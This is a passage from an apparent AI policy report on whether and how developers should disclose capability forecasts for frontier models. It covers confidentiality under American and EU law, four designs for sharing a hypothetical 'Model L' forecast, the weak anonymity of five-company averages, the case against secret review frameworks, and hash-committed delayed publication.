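Belfield considers these concerns separately for each of the eight items on his list. He applies a test from the Seoul commitments, which let companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

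| Information | Main concern | Belfield's view |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Rivals could estimate the release date and try to beat it | Weigh this against the benefit to schools, job centres and others that need time to prepare |
| Compute | Rivals could estimate costs and performance | Weigh this against better public forecasts and estimates of energy use |
| Training data | Rivals could find valuable sources, and copyright holders could find evidence for lawsuits | Weigh this against a better-informed public debate |
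| Expected capability and risk | Rivals could estimate performance and costs | Weigh this against accountability and better forecasting across the industry |
| Monitoring during training | Attackers could learn about weaknesses | Reassure the public, but leave out details that increase risk |
| Computing cluster | Rivals could estimate costs, and attackers could choose a target | Weigh the commercial harm; give full details only to the home government if publishing them would increase risk |
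| Security measures | Attackers could learn about weaknesses | Publish whether security is good enough, and give the details to the home government |
| Who will test the model | Few concerns, since developers name their testers later anyway | Safe to publish |

His advice is clearest about security and testers. He lists the harms and benefits of publishing a capability forecast but doesn't say which are greater, and the answer may depend on the forecast. If Model L had only a 2% chance of passing the hacking threshold, publishing that figure would give thieves little reason to attack. At 66%, publishing it would do more harm, but hospitals and power companies would also have more reason to want the warning.

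### How American law protects a filing

President Biden's 2023 order required reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* protects this information if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers it confidential. Officials may then disclose it only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

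This is strong protection against rivals and journalists, but the clause covers only information that the government obtains under that section of the law. A voluntary briefing might need its own agreement. The fine is tiny compared with what a trader could earn from a leak, so the main deterrent is the threat of prison.

The clause makes no explicit exception for sharing a filing with Congress or allied governments. A paragraph about price-control records from the early 1950s did include an exception for Congress, but lawmakers repealed that paragraph in 1992. An agency could therefore refuse to give Model L's forecast to a committee, and the committee could reply that a general ban on disclosure doesn't limit its power to investigate.

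The Act could also lapse. A stopgap law extended it to 11 December 2026, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Under the section, the president's power to demand information lasts two years after the Act ends, but a developer might challenge a request made during that time.

Journalists and rivals could also request the forecast under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Model L's forecast would probably qualify, but a developer that had already told investors about the 85% score would find it hard to argue that the figure was confidential.

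The act doesn't let agencies use its exemptions to withhold information from Congress. Committees often agree to keep company secrets, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a hearing. A member could read out Model L's forecast, and the developer would have no legal remedy.

### Confidentiality in Europe

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. *Recital 167* of the Act's preamble gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and lists public and national security among the interests they should protect.

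Article 78 has clearer rules about foreign governments than the American law. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The confidentiality rules also don't prevent the Commission and member states from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. If the AI Office learned from a filing that Model L was likely to be good at hacking, it could warn national cyber agencies.

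A citizen could ask for the forecast under the EU's law on public access to documents. That law protects commercial interests, but officials must still release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so a developer can't be sure its forecast will stay secret.

A developer might also claim that almost everything is a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) says such claims make the AI Act harder to enforce. Model L's developer has a good reason to hide the site's security arrangements but a weaker one to hide the name of the test it used.

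### Home governments and allies

Belfield would give the most sensitive information to a developer's "home government", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. Under Europe's Code of Practice, however, these companies send a foreign regulator their estimates of when they will reach the next risk tier.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

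Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it has not lost all early access to the companies' models.

These restrictions concern finished models, and a forecast is less dangerous to share because nobody can use it to attack a hospital. But officials who want to patch American systems before allies can test a model may also want to keep early warnings to themselves. British hospitals would then have less time to prepare for Model L, although anyone who stole it could attack them as easily as American ones. Conner lists as an open question whether the American review framework prevents developers from sharing models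 with foreign governments.

### Four designs

A government could circulate Model L's forecast in four ways. The table shows what each audience would see.

| Design | Public, rivals and thieves | Officials who receive the filing | Other agencies, hospitals and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public statement | The whole forecast | The whole forecast | The whole forecast |
| Public summary with a confidential annex | "A model we plan to train this year may pass our hacking threshold. We will strengthen security first." | The whole forecast | The summary, plus any details that officials may share |
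| Filing to one cleared unit | Nothing | The whole forecast, for a few staff | A warning such as "Fix these weaknesses before August", if the unit sends one |
| Anonymous industry-wide totals | "Five companies put the average chance of passing the threshold this year at 20%." | The same average, unless the organisers also give them the separate answers | The same average |

Publishing a forecast in full gives every defender the same warning, lets outsiders compare the forecast with the result, and prevents traders from profiting from early access. But it also gives rivals and thieves the information they want, and a developer that knew this would probably make its forecasts vague.

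A public summary with a confidential annex keeps the most harmful details out of public view, but the developer could make the summary so vague that it is true of almost any model. Officials could prevent this by setting a format, for example by requiring developers to state in every summary whether the chance of passing each threshold is below 10%, between 10% and 50%, or higher. Model L would fall into the top band, so a thief would learn that it was worth stealing but not its exact score, dates or location.

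Developers can best protect their forecasts from leaks by filing them with one security-cleared unit. Mulani and Whittlestone propose letting only a few trusted staff read complete reports, and they think a small unit with strong security is unlikely to leak. Developers and officials would agree on rules for sharing the information further, and software could eventually enforce those rules.

The more people who can read a forecast, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 1.5% with three readers and 63% with 200. The 0.5% is invented, and the rate at a security agency may be lower.

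A small unit may also fail to use the warning. Its three members may know little about hospitals or power grids, and they may be too cautious to tell those who do. *Responsible Reporting* suggests sending different information to different agencies, such as cyber forecasts to a cybersecurity agency. This brings in more expertise but also lets more people see the forecasts. It says recipients should be able to protect, understand and act on the forecasts, and be independent enough to do so impartially.

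### How little anonymity five companies have

Anonymous totals, such as those discussed by signatories of the European Code of Practice, are meant to warn a government without exposing any company. They work well when hundreds of companies answer, but only a handful train frontier models.

Suppose five developers each state the probability that one of their models will pass the hacking threshold this year. Model L's developer answers 66%, and the others answer 10%, 10%, 8% and 6%. The organisers publish only the average, 20%.

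A rival that answered 10% can work out roughly what Model L's developer answered, even though the organisers were supposed to hide it. The five answers add up to 100 points, so the other four add up to 90. The rival knows from public information that three of those companies have no large training run planned, and assumes that each answered 10% or less. If so, Model L's developer must have answered between 60% and 90%.

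A second survey can reveal the rest. If Model L's developer drops out six months later and nobody else changes their answer, the average of the remaining four is 8.5%. Any reader can now work out the missing answer:

5 × 20 − 4 × 8.5 = 66

Rounding the averages helps to hide a developer's answer. If the organisers rounded the first average to the nearest ten points, the true figure could be anything from 15% to 25%, and the rival could conclude only that the developer had answered 35% or more. But a government could then miss a rise from 16% to 24%, which might be an important warning.

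Hiding developers' names doesn't help much if their answers mention specific tests. *Responsible Reporting* notes that readers may recognise a developer from the evaluations it ran. It therefore recommends anonymity mainly for reports that go to other developers and outside experts, and naming developers to governments that can keep the names secret.

Under their 1996 guidelines for health care, American competition authorities generally accepted exchanges of price and wage data if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, none accounted for more than 25% of it, and readers couldn't identify anyone's data. The five-company average would meet the requirements on number and share, because each answer has a weight of 20%. It would fail the identification requirement, and it would fail the age requirement because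 forecasts are about the future. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, calling them outdated, so companies can't rely on them even for old data.

### The case against secrecy

The designs that protect developers best also make it hardest for the public to judge the government. If one unit received Model L's forecast in January and did nothing, nobody outside would know it had been warned. Officials could also use a filing to favour one company or punish another, then cite secrecy to avoid explaining why.

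The American review of finished models shows why people worry about this. In his June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for review, but he did not require the voluntary framework for access to models to be classified. Officials finished that framework in August, according to CBS News, but have not published it.

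De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release. She objects that developers don't know which models the review covers, how long it can last or how to appeal. She writes that in the weeks before the framework was due, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, with no warning to customers. The administration also reportedly told its own testing centre to stop publishing model assessments.

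Secret rules may favour large companies too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published. If a government kept its rules for capability forecasts secret, companies that had read them would have an advantage over newcomers, who would have to guess which forecasts led to delays.

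In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reports that critics suspect the administration may be using the framework to hide corruption. The allegation is unproven, but as long as the framework is secret, outsiders have little evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

De Mooy proposes keeping technical findings secret but publishing the rules and outcomes. She points to export controls, where the government published the encryption strength or computing speed that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she wants unclassified criteria that let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

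The same approach would suit forecasts. A government could publish the rule that a 50% chance of passing a hacking threshold requires stronger security, without publishing the 66% forecast for Model L. A developer could then try to file a forecast of 49% to avoid the requirement, so officials would still need to check its reasoning. Yearly figures would have the same anonymity problem as the industry survey. If officials reported that they had delayed one training run, readers would probably guess which developer was involved.

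### Publishing later

Most of the harm from publishing a forecast comes from publishing it too early. Once Model L is on the market, rivals can test it themselves, and a January forecast of its release date is no use to them. Officials could therefore keep the forecast secret until a fixed time after release, then publish it with the result and what they did in response. They would need to set a publication deadline for models that the developer never releases, and could keep details of the site's security secret for longer.

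Readers would need proof that nobody had changed the forecast in the meantime. In January the developer could run the text through a public formula that turns it into a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Changing a single digit of the forecast would produce a different hash. Once the forecast was public, anyone could run it through the same formula and check whether the result matched the published hash.

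A rival might try to work out the forecast early by hashing every likely wording and percentage, so the developer would have to add a long random number to the text before calculating the hash. The developer would also have to file the forecast with an official or auditor. Otherwise it could publish hashes of ten different forecasts in January and later reveal only the one that came true.

Publishing the forecasts late would let outsiders judge developers and officials on their records, but it wouldn't help a hospital prepare for Model L, because the hospital needs a warning before August.
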